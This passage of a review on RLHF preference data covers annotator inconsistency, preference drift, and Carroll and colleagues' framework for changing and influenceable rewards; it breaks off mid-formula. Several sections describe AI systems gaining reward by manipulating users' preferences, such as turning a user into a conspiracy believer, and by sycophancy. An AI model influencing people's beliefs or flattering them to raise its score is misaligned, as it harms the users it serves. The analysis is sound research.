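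The PRISM figures should be read with caution. A median of 56 percent fits badly with an overall rate of 20 percent. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, with a conflict rate of 55 percent, so the median probably comes from this much larger set. The matching used only the prompts, so a pair can contain two different replies. In PRISM, people scored several models' replies to the same opening prompt, which would produce thousands of such pairs. Someone who scores one model's reply 85 and another's 40 has expressed a preference without contradicting herself.

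Even in the smaller set, 135 of the 136 conflicts had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. So neither the 20 percent nor the 56 percent is a pure measure of how much people's judgments change over time.

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 conflicts in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the conflicts into four types: non-attitudes, where the person has no preference; constructed preferences, which depend on what stood out at the time; measurement artifacts, which come from a misread reply or a confusing task; and genuine but unsettled preferences, where the person has a real view but hasn't finished forming it.

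| Type | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

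The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They could think of no reason to like or dislike a reply to "Hello", so they classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, such as whether one can bury a geocache. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and the researchers classified none of these as non-attitudes. Their evidence for missing preferences in PRISM therefore comes from small talk and simple factual questions, although Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about questions of value.

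The same greeting may also get different scores simply because a person who scores several replies together marks each one relative to the others. It could get 50 beside a friendlier greeting and 100 beside a broken one. Unstable scores also don't necessarily mean unstable choices. Someone who scores "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 might still prefer it to an insult every time. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences on tasks with clear differences in quality.

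### Different wording in PluriHarms

The PluriHarms analysis uses only seven pairs of prompts to test whether people respond to a prompt's meaning or its wording. A researcher judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In each of the other four, one prompt was supposed to be worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail or concerned younger children.

One pair contained two versions of a question about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. An annotator gave 100 to the version about overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, and 0 to the version about changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Across the three equivalent pairs, 29 percent of the gaps between an annotator's two scores were larger than 15 points, and 17 percent were larger than 30.

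The 29 percent figure is a better guide than the headline 36 percent, because the headline comparison counts any gap of 15 points as a conflict, even when the two prompts deserve different scores. In the paper's more detailed breakdown, about 106 gaps of more than 15 points came from annotators who rated the worse prompt as more harmful, as the researchers thought they should. In one pair, almost half the annotators rated a request for pupils' personal details as more harmful than a question about how a school records grades.

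In 8 percent of cases, people scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the more harmful one. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such reversals as likely non-attitudes, though they allow that the annotator may have misread the scale.

For training, the effect of wording on the average score matters more than its effect on individual annotators' scores. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22 percent of annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart, because individual changes in opposite directions cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65. Training a model on those scores would teach it to treat the second phrasing as safer.

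That is an error only if the prompts are equivalent. The second asks for a plan to maximise power output, and some readers may have taken it for an engineering question. A survey by Ghafouri and colleagues also varied the wording of two PluriHarms prompts. Scores shifted by an average of 18 points, but only 15 people took part and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair of wordings.

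### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on averaging to cancel out inconsistent annotators' errors, because those annotators in PluriHarms were also more permissive, rather than scoring too high as often as too low. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift that results from filtering. But if the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the two halves' averages.

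The measure of consistency here doesn't use repeated items at all. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five of her ratings, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of the same number of } a\text{'s scores drawn at random}}.$$

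A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Most annotators averaged below 1, so knowing the theme helped to predict their scores.

But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose five self-harm prompts range from a cautious question to a request for a method. One annotator scores them all 90, while another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to reflect the differences. If random draws from the second annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,000, her ratio is 0.8, while the first annotator's is zero. The second annotator counts as less consistent, though she may have read the prompts more carefully. Someone who gives a high score to everything in a dangerous theme will have a high average and a low ratio. That could explain part of the strong negative correlation ($-0.65$) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between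 inconsistency and harm scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. To estimate this, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted it as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In the appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed verdict when the draws came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but they don't show how these numbers lead to 18.6 percent. It is safer to conclude only that, with five labels per prompt, the choice of annotators can change a fair number of verdicts. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

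A developer couldn't screen out inconsistent labellers by age, education, politics or psychological traits, because these explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. The variance between themes was more than four times the variance between people. This suggests that labellers are unsure about particular themes, so excluding a few people would not solve the problem.

Checking consistency directly would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5 to 8 percent of each person's items hidden repeats, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5 percent rate adds \$250 to a \$5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful labellers. If a labeller's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 80 percent, an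 estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Asking labellers to judge the same items again also doesn't reveal whether they interpret the instructions differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could give the same labels each time, and their disagreement about the word would look like a difference in preferences.

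### Two readers and a thousand sentences

A recent study outside RLHF used hidden repeats. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined why the phrase "rather than" has become so common in papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 uses of the phrase and marked whether it annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 sentences from early on reappeared later under new identifiers.

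The first reader gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated sentences (76 percent) and the second to 67 (84 percent). Most sentences annoyed neither of them, so a reader who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would still have matched herself nearly two thirds of the time. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", and only seven of the first reader's and two of the second's involved "annoying".

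The repeats within a batch gave little sign of drift, but the second reader found 5.6 percent of the recent uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, with no clear trend inside either one. Her threshold seems to have shifted because of something about the day or something that happened between the days. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rise across the whole sequence fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). The first reader felt that she was becoming more annoyed as she went, but her rate for recent papers was 11.5 percent in the first batch and 11.6 in the second, so a developer who relied on labellers to report their own drift would have suspected her rather than the second reader.

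The two readers rarely agreed about which uses were annoying. The first marked 91 and the second 66, but they both marked only 19. Each agreed with herself more than with the other, which suggests that much of their disagreement was a lasting difference in taste. We can't infer from their results how often RLHF labellers change their minds, because both readers co-wrote the study and expected recent papers to annoy them more, and because they judged one phrase at a time instead of comparing replies.

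Zamaraeva and colleagues list several ways in which labelling can change a labeller. Repeated exposure can make an irritation stronger, and practice can teach people to notice patterns they had missed. A category can also widen when clear examples become rare. David Levari and colleagues found this effect in 2018, and neither warnings nor incentives stopped it. In safety work, as models improve and seriously harmful replies become rarer, labellers might begin to mark milder replies as harmful. The developer would then see a steady rate of harm even though the replies had improved.

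### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a more specific cause of drift. Stressful working conditions may change how labellers feel and what they pay attention to, and therefore which replies they prefer. Under this hypothesis, strained labellers favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. Averaging would not remove this shift, because the shift would move many labels in the same direction.

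The strain could come from workers moving between preference labelling and screening violent or abusive material, and carrying the effects of one job into the other. It could also come from the preference work itself, if that includes distressing prompts about suicide or abuse. Public reports describe heavy workloads, repeated exposure to disturbing content and little psychological support, but mainly among content moderators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that they have no direct evidence of such a change in RLHF labellers, and that public sources rarely show whether the same people do both jobs.

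The most direct of the five predictions is that a labeller's preference for unconditional validation rises steadily with her total exposure to distressing content. Only companies that hold records on individual labellers can test this. They would have to separate the effect of exposure from changes in the mix of tasks, perhaps by giving labellers the same comparisons before and after randomly assigned blocks of distressing material.

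The other four predictions are about finished models. The pattern should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions. Models whose labellers came from different populations and worked under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma. When a user is in distress, affected models should give more validation relative to redirection. On borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, they should tend to offer support where other models give a formulaic refusal.

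Outsiders can test these four, but they would learn little about labellers from the results. A company that wanted a comforting assistant could produce the same behaviour on purpose, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. They compare their hypothesis with a simple alternative, that training makes a model equally warm on every subject. But a rested labeller would also want more warmth in a reply to someone grieving than in a reply about tax, so a model being warm mainly when users are distressed is no evidence that its labellers were strained.

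The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for the prompt's topic, the model version and changes in the instructions, or if individual labellers showed no drift within a session. Researchers could use timestamps and the share of disturbing prompts a labeller has recently seen as proxies for strain.

### Learning the task

Fatigue and strain make later labels worse, but practice can make them better. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described a related effect in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people who grade the outputs of language models. Participants needed criteria to start grading, but they worked out some of the criteria only by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that people can't fully settle their standards before seeing the outputs.

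Suppose a labeller notices on her thirtieth comparison that a confident reply cites a study that doesn't exist. From then on she checks references and marks such replies down. When earlier comparisons are repeated without her knowledge to test her consistency, her new labels contradict her old ones. A colleague who never checks references might repeat every label perfectly. If the developer removes inconsistent labellers, the reward model is trained on the colleague's labels and not on hers.

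In this case the developer can tell that the labeller has improved, because anyone can look up the missing study. The developer could save most of the early labels by asking her to review her first thirty comparisons. It is harder to judge a labeller who starts the day preferring rhymed poems and ends it preferring unrhymed ones. She may have learned to hear something she had missed, or she may be bored with rhyme, and hidden repeats would give the same result in both cases.

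## Whose preferences count when a person changes

Suppose the labeller firmly prefers rhymed poems in the morning and unrhymed ones in the evening, and the change isn't due to boredom or carelessness. Even with an exact record of both preferences, the developer still has to decide which kind of poem the assistant should write for her, and further measurement will not help with that decision.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant must either override her current request or ignore the instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

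Combining Alice's preferences over time is a little like combining those of different people, except that the assistant's actions affect which preferences she will have later. If its designers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She then eats badly but feels content, and by her final preferences the assistant has done a good job. This is an example of induced change.

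### A decision problem with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, while a DR-MDP has a family of them:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states of the world and the system's actions, as before. Each $\theta$ is a possible state of mind for the person, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the reward she would give, in that state of mind, to an action $a$ that takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, so an action can change both.

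This notation lets a person in one state of mind evaluate what happens to her in another. For example, when sober, she can give a low score to a fifth drink that she would enjoy when drunk.

In practice, $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available method of learning rewards would infer from the person at that moment. Such methods also pick up cravings and mistaken beliefs, so a change in $R_\theta$ isn't always a change in values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a single true underlying reward function. They assume that every $R_\theta$ is known, along with how each action changes the person. The assumption is unrealistic, but it separates the question of which preferences to serve from the difficulty of measuring them.

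A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step, whatever state of mind the person is in at that step. The horizon is the number of steps in that total. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. Otherwise, nobody has to choose between the person's possible reward functions, because one policy is optimal under all of them.

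### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and at each step an AI system either shows him some or does nothing. At the next step, he is a believer if the system showed him some and his natural self if it did nothing.

Natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing him conspiracy theories at −100. As a believer, he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing him the theories at 100. In each state of mind, he applies that state's scores to every step, even steps when he would be in the other state. The table shows the total scores over three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state.

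| Plan | Preferences used as the standard | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | Bob's at each step | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Always show | Bob's at each step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never show | Natural Bob's | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Always show | Natural Bob's | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Never show | The believer's | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Always show | The believer's | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

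The best plan by natural Bob's standard is the worst by the believer's, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Using Bob's preferences at each step seems fair, because he is the one living through that step. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. Over three, turning him into a believer scores higher, by 100 to 30, and each further step adds 90 to the difference. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

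Judging everything by the preferences Bob starts with would protect him here, but this initial-reward objective protects whatever preferences he had when the developer measured them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories at that point, always showing them to him scores 300 and stopping scores −300. If he later came to doubt the theories by chance, a system with this objective would try to make him believe them again. Refitting the score on fresh labels may not help, because a believer will still ask for conspiracy theories. In a more ordinary example from the paper, a therapy chatbot learns a reward model from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns even if the user would have questioned them later.

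Optimizing the initial-reward objective can also change the preferences it is based on. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would now give every further step a score of −10.

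Many readers will feel that natural Bob's preferences should count because the system created the believer. Carroll and colleagues respond with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of natural Bob and energised Diana in place of the believer. Someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can't justify both with a rule that uses only these numbers. The cases differ in what conspiracy theories and exercise are, or in how each changes a person, and the scores don't include that information.

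### When influence pays

To decide whether a system has influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of her later states of mind compared with inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person, whether as a means to a higher score or only as a side effect. This baseline is hard to apply to a chatbot because even a refusal is a kind of action.

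Suppose a reader scores a plain answer 3 and a page of lists 2, but after seven days of nothing but lists, she would score lists 4 and plain answers 1. If we score each day by her preferences that day, switching her to lists loses one point a day for a week compared with plain answers, then gains one point a day, so it breaks even after 14 days. Over 10 days, plain answers are better (30 points against 26), but over 30 days lists are better (106 against 90).

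Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions, no chance events and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, influencing the person will score higher under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough.

Shortening the planning horizon can remove this incentive but create others. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users distrust the site later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it. Planning further ahead may prevent this, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. But a longer horizon may also let a system learn to increase its reward by making users addicted.

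Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, so it gives the language model no reason to spend a week changing a reader's taste. It can still reward influence within the reply. A labeller reads the whole reply before she judges it, so she judges it in the state of mind it has put her in. Flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can all win her vote. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, as an example. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 over this behaviour.)

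A system that seems to optimize only one step ahead may in effect optimize over a longer horizon. Suppose a video site always recommends whatever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then retrains the predictor on the results. Each round of retraining improves the policy for the whole session. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, the site ends up with the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. The same could happen if a developer scored an assistant's replies by whether users were still subscribed a month later.

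### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table shows what a system would do under each one if it started with natural Bob or with Derek while he still has his ambition. Diana's column would be the same as Bob's.

| Objective | Preferences used as the standard | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Turns him into a believer | Leaves him alone |
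| Final reward | Those held at the end | Turns him into a believer | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
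| Myopic | Those held now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All those he could reach, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The argument for the final-reward objective is that people judge better in hindsight. But this objective is also the most open to manipulation, because the system can change the preferences it is scored by. Even over a single step, turning Bob into a believer scores 100 by the believer's standard, while doing nothing scores only 10 by natural Bob's.

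The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for the ways a person would have changed anyway. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories by himself, the system would take that into account. But the system gets no credit for helping him change faster or further than he would have alone. The objective also fails in the case of Derek, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had helped him to act on it.

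The constrained objective maximises real-time reward using only policies that leave the person's states of mind on their natural course. This rules out manipulation, but also most of what people want from a tutor or a therapist. Doing nothing is the only policy it allows in most of the paper's examples.

A myopic system optimizes only for reward at the next step. It wouldn't draw a user into conspiracy theories, but it would keep showing them to a user who already believed them, and it would show clickbait to a user who hadn't yet learned to distrust it. It also can't carry out any helpful plan that lowers reward at first.

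Under the privileged objective, the designer picks one reward function and uses it throughout. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can ask such an idealized person what she wants, so someone has to guess. If the designer instead picks a reward function that the person actually has, the system may still lead her away from it, as it does when the designer picks Derek's ambition.

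ParetoUD is one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, along with the constrained one. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the standard of $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other beats by some reward functions without losing by any. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD permits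 the system to encourage either career and is silent on which.

The veto makes this objective cautious, and it extends even to states of mind that only manipulation could produce. Suppose the system could also show Bob cooking videos, which natural Bob scores 20 and the believer scores −101. Natural Bob would prefer them to being shown nothing, and he is the only Bob who will exist if the system never shows him a conspiracy theory. ParetoUD still rules the videos out, because the believer would slightly prefer being shown nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy to pass, and suggest that in such cases designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

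### Making the state of mind an input

Defenders of a single score could respond by making Bob's state of mind another input to the reward function, like the day of the week.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this could mean two things. One is that the score for each step comes from Bob's state of mind at that step. That is the real-time objective, which turns him into a believer. The other leaves open how the function should use the input, so someone still has to choose among the eight objectives or find a ninth. A reader's wish for long answers at weekends doesn't conflict with her wish for short ones on Mondays, because each wish is only about its own day. But natural Bob's wishes also cover the days on which he would be a believer, so they can conflict with the wishes he would have then.

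Another of their examples shows how the first reading can fail badly. A person has two states of mind, and the system can act or do nothing. In her ordinary state, she scores doing nothing 5 and acting 0. In the altered state, which follows whenever the system acts, she scores them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by five points in both states, so the right choice is the same whichever state's preferences count. But over three steps, inaction earns a real-time reward of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while acting twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system would therefore act, against her preference in both states.

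Her two reward functions differ only in that the altered one is 20 points higher throughout. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so comparisons between replies could never reveal that difference. If a developer happened to subtract the 20 points, the incentive to alter her would disappear.

A single number is still enough in a formal sense, but only after the designer has decided how to value whole histories. She can then write a reward function that takes the full history as input, returns zero at every step before the last, and returns the history's value at the last step. Carroll and colleagues prove that this method reproduces any of the objectives they consider that assign a value to each history.

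### Parfit and Pettigrew

Derek takes his name and his ambition from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want to be one later, and that he has since lost this wish. Few people would say that his old wish gives him a reason to write poems today. But many of them think he should take account of his future wishes, such as for a decent pension. Past wishes should count too if wishes count equally whenever someone has them. If they don't count because he no longer has them, it isn't obvious why future ones should count when he doesn't have them yet.

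Some desires don't raise this problem because they depend on the person still having them when the time comes. Someone who wants to go swimming tomorrow usually wants to go only if she still feels like it then. Alice's request, by contrast, was specifically meant to apply after she had changed her mind.

Parfit discusses a similar request in his story of a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to, which he does in middle age. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and that the older man can't release her from it. On this view, Alice's assistant should refuse the fast food. But the young Russian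 expected his ideals to fade, while another person might change their mind because they have learned something, and an observer might find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide anyway. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, each with its own utility function, and combines them in a weighted average:

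$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x).$$

Each local utility $u_i$ represents what the person values at a particular time. The global utility $U$ combines these, and she should use it to make decisions.

To apply this to Bob, we let his self at each of the three steps judge the whole plan he lives through. If the system does nothing, all three selves are natural and give the plan 30. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the first self gives the plan −300 and the two believers each give it 300. With equal weights the average is 100, so this plan scores higher than doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher only if the first self gets more than 45 percent of the weight. The result therefore depends on the weights, and the method counts the believers as full members of the group although the system created them.

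Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal is progress but raise two difficulties. One is that a person's plans may become inconsistent if she resets the weights at every decision. Suppose Alice always gives her present self 60 percent of the weight. On Monday she values a pizza on Friday at −10, and on Friday she will value it at 10. On Monday the pizza's combined value is −2, so she decides against it. On Friday it is 2, so she orders it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

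The other difficulty is that a person's utility function may already include concern for their future selves. Natural Bob's −100 presumably already reflects the fact that he would be happy as a believer. If so, giving the believer a separate weight counts his happiness twice.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a more basic doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that some choices change a person so deeply that she has no rational basis for making them. Her best-known example is choosing whether to become a vampire when everyone who has become one is delighted. Like Bob the believer, the vampires approve of the change by standards it gave them. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's book did not convince her.

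### Asking again after the consequences

Another proposal is to let people revise their judgments after seeing what came of a reply. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that collects such revisions. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, the extension prompts her to rate the conversation for accuracy, trust, relevance and other qualities. It then monitors her Gmail. If she opens an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows her the old conversation and prompts her to say whether she would now rate it differently. It also requests permission to share her browsing history from the time between the two ratings.

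Eight people used it for two weeks. The extension recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Every quality changed for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. With five independent tests, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual threshold when nothing has changed. The clarity result also suggests that the tests had little data. If 29 ratings fall and none rise, the p-value should be tiny. The usual approximation gives 0.068 for four falls and no rises, so the researchers probably compared one average per person, and only four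 people's clarity averages had changed.

The interviews explain some of the revisions. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it no longer existed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance. But the repeated questions made one participant more suspicious of flattering answers in general, so the extension itself may have changed people's judgments. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias. They don't claim that the later rating is the correct one, and they didn't train a model on the results.

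The later rating has a clear advantage when the person has learned a fact. The participant with the outdated policy wanted accurate information all along, so her first rating was wrong by her own standard at the time. Asking again doesn't help in Bob's case, because if the extension had prompted him for a second rating after he became a believer, he would have given the conspiracy theories full marks. Training on later ratings alone comes close to the final-reward objective and creates the same incentive to change the person giving the ratings.

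Keeping both ratings would help. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, and would require people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. This stricter test correctly rules out Bob's case, but it also rules out Diana's, because she doesn't want the nudge while she is tired. ParetoUD extends the same idea from single nudges to whole policies, and is overcautious for the same reason.

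### Present wishes and acceptable help

Some would defend the real-time objective even in Bob's case. If the scores are right, he loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so perhaps the system should make him a believer and our discomfort is just prejudice against a life he would enjoy. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare them between states of mind, and philosophers dispute both. A defender might add that if natural Bob really hated the prospect, he would have given it a much lower score. Over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns 800 and never showing them earns 100, so he would have to score the first step below −800 to stop the system from showing them. But if he may adjust his scores to get his way, so may the believer, and each could keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's.

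Following a person's present wishes, without summing over her different selves, has a stronger case. At each moment the system plans by the preferences she has now, including her wishes about the future, and replans when they change. Carroll and colleagues liken this to Parfit's present-aim theory, which holds that a person's present aims determine what it is rational for her to do. The system leaves natural Bob alone, gives Alice her fast food, and pushes Derek into poetry while he wants to be a poet but stops once he is unhappy. It never holds anyone to a wish she has given up, and its designer doesn't have to decide which of her selves is wisest.

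This approach protects people from their assistant's opinions about what is good for them, but it doesn't let them bind their future selves. Alice could never make a request that still held after her resolve weakened, and the young Russian's wife would have to hand back the land. The approach also doesn't protect someone who has already changed for bad reasons. If something other than the system had made Bob believe in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him for as long as he wanted them.

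Carroll and colleagues find some hope in the fact that people can help friends who change, usually in ways everyone considers acceptable, without a theory of what would be optimal. Similarly, people hold elections even though voting theorists have proved that no method of combining votes meets every reasonable requirement. A friend also knows things that Bob's and Diana's scores leave out, such as the difference between exercise and conspiracy theories. Designers could supply some of this knowledge by letting people directly rate changes in themselves. Diana, when rested, might say she welcomes a push towards exercise, and Bob might say he doesn't want a machine to alter his politics.

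The comparison with friends has limits. A friend tries one or two ways of persuading someone, but training selects whatever scores best across a very large number of attempts, so a small flaw in the score matters more. A widely used assistant may also influence millions of people in the same direction, while a friend influences only a few.

Even so, aiming for acceptable help changes what the assistant has to do. When Alice asks for fast food, it could remind her of her earlier request, ask whether anything has changed, and order the food if she still wants it. It should have refused by her earlier standard and ordered at once by her present one, but she might well find this response acceptable on both days.

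## Whether the loss shows in trained models

An assistant needs a record of Alice's earlier request to remind her of it. Reward models usually receive no information about the person or situation behind a label. This matters less if developers can easily add that context, or if leaving it out hardly changes the language models they train.

### Reward models that read a context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of replies comes with two contexts, and the better reply in one context is the worse reply in the other. For example, a student who asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza needs one about vitamins and the history of the dish for a nutrition class, but one about sales for a business competition. A reward model that isn't given the context can do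 no better than chance on these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the material, and in a check of 100 samples, people agreed with its labels at least 95 percent of the time.

The researchers further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from this dataset and another public one. The table shows the percentage of choices each version predicted correctly.

| Test | Retrained, no context | Original, with context | Retrained, with context |
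|---|---|---|---|
| Context is a short criterion | 51.1 | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| Context is a scenario | 51.1 | 74.9 | 96.2 |
| Another group's instructions as context | 51.7 | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.2 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 saw the choice first | 77.2 | 85.9 | 90.9 |

The last two rows use 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. Nobody had recorded the visitors' situations, so GPT-4 made them up. When GPT-4 used only the prompt and the replies, the added context helped the retrained model predict just nine more of the 1,000 choices. The large gain in the last row came from contexts that GPT-4 wrote using the visitor's choice as well, so they could contain the answer.

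Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that explains this pattern. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true score gap between two replies in the true context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the reward model's estimate of it. If the model works from a guessed context $\hat c$, then

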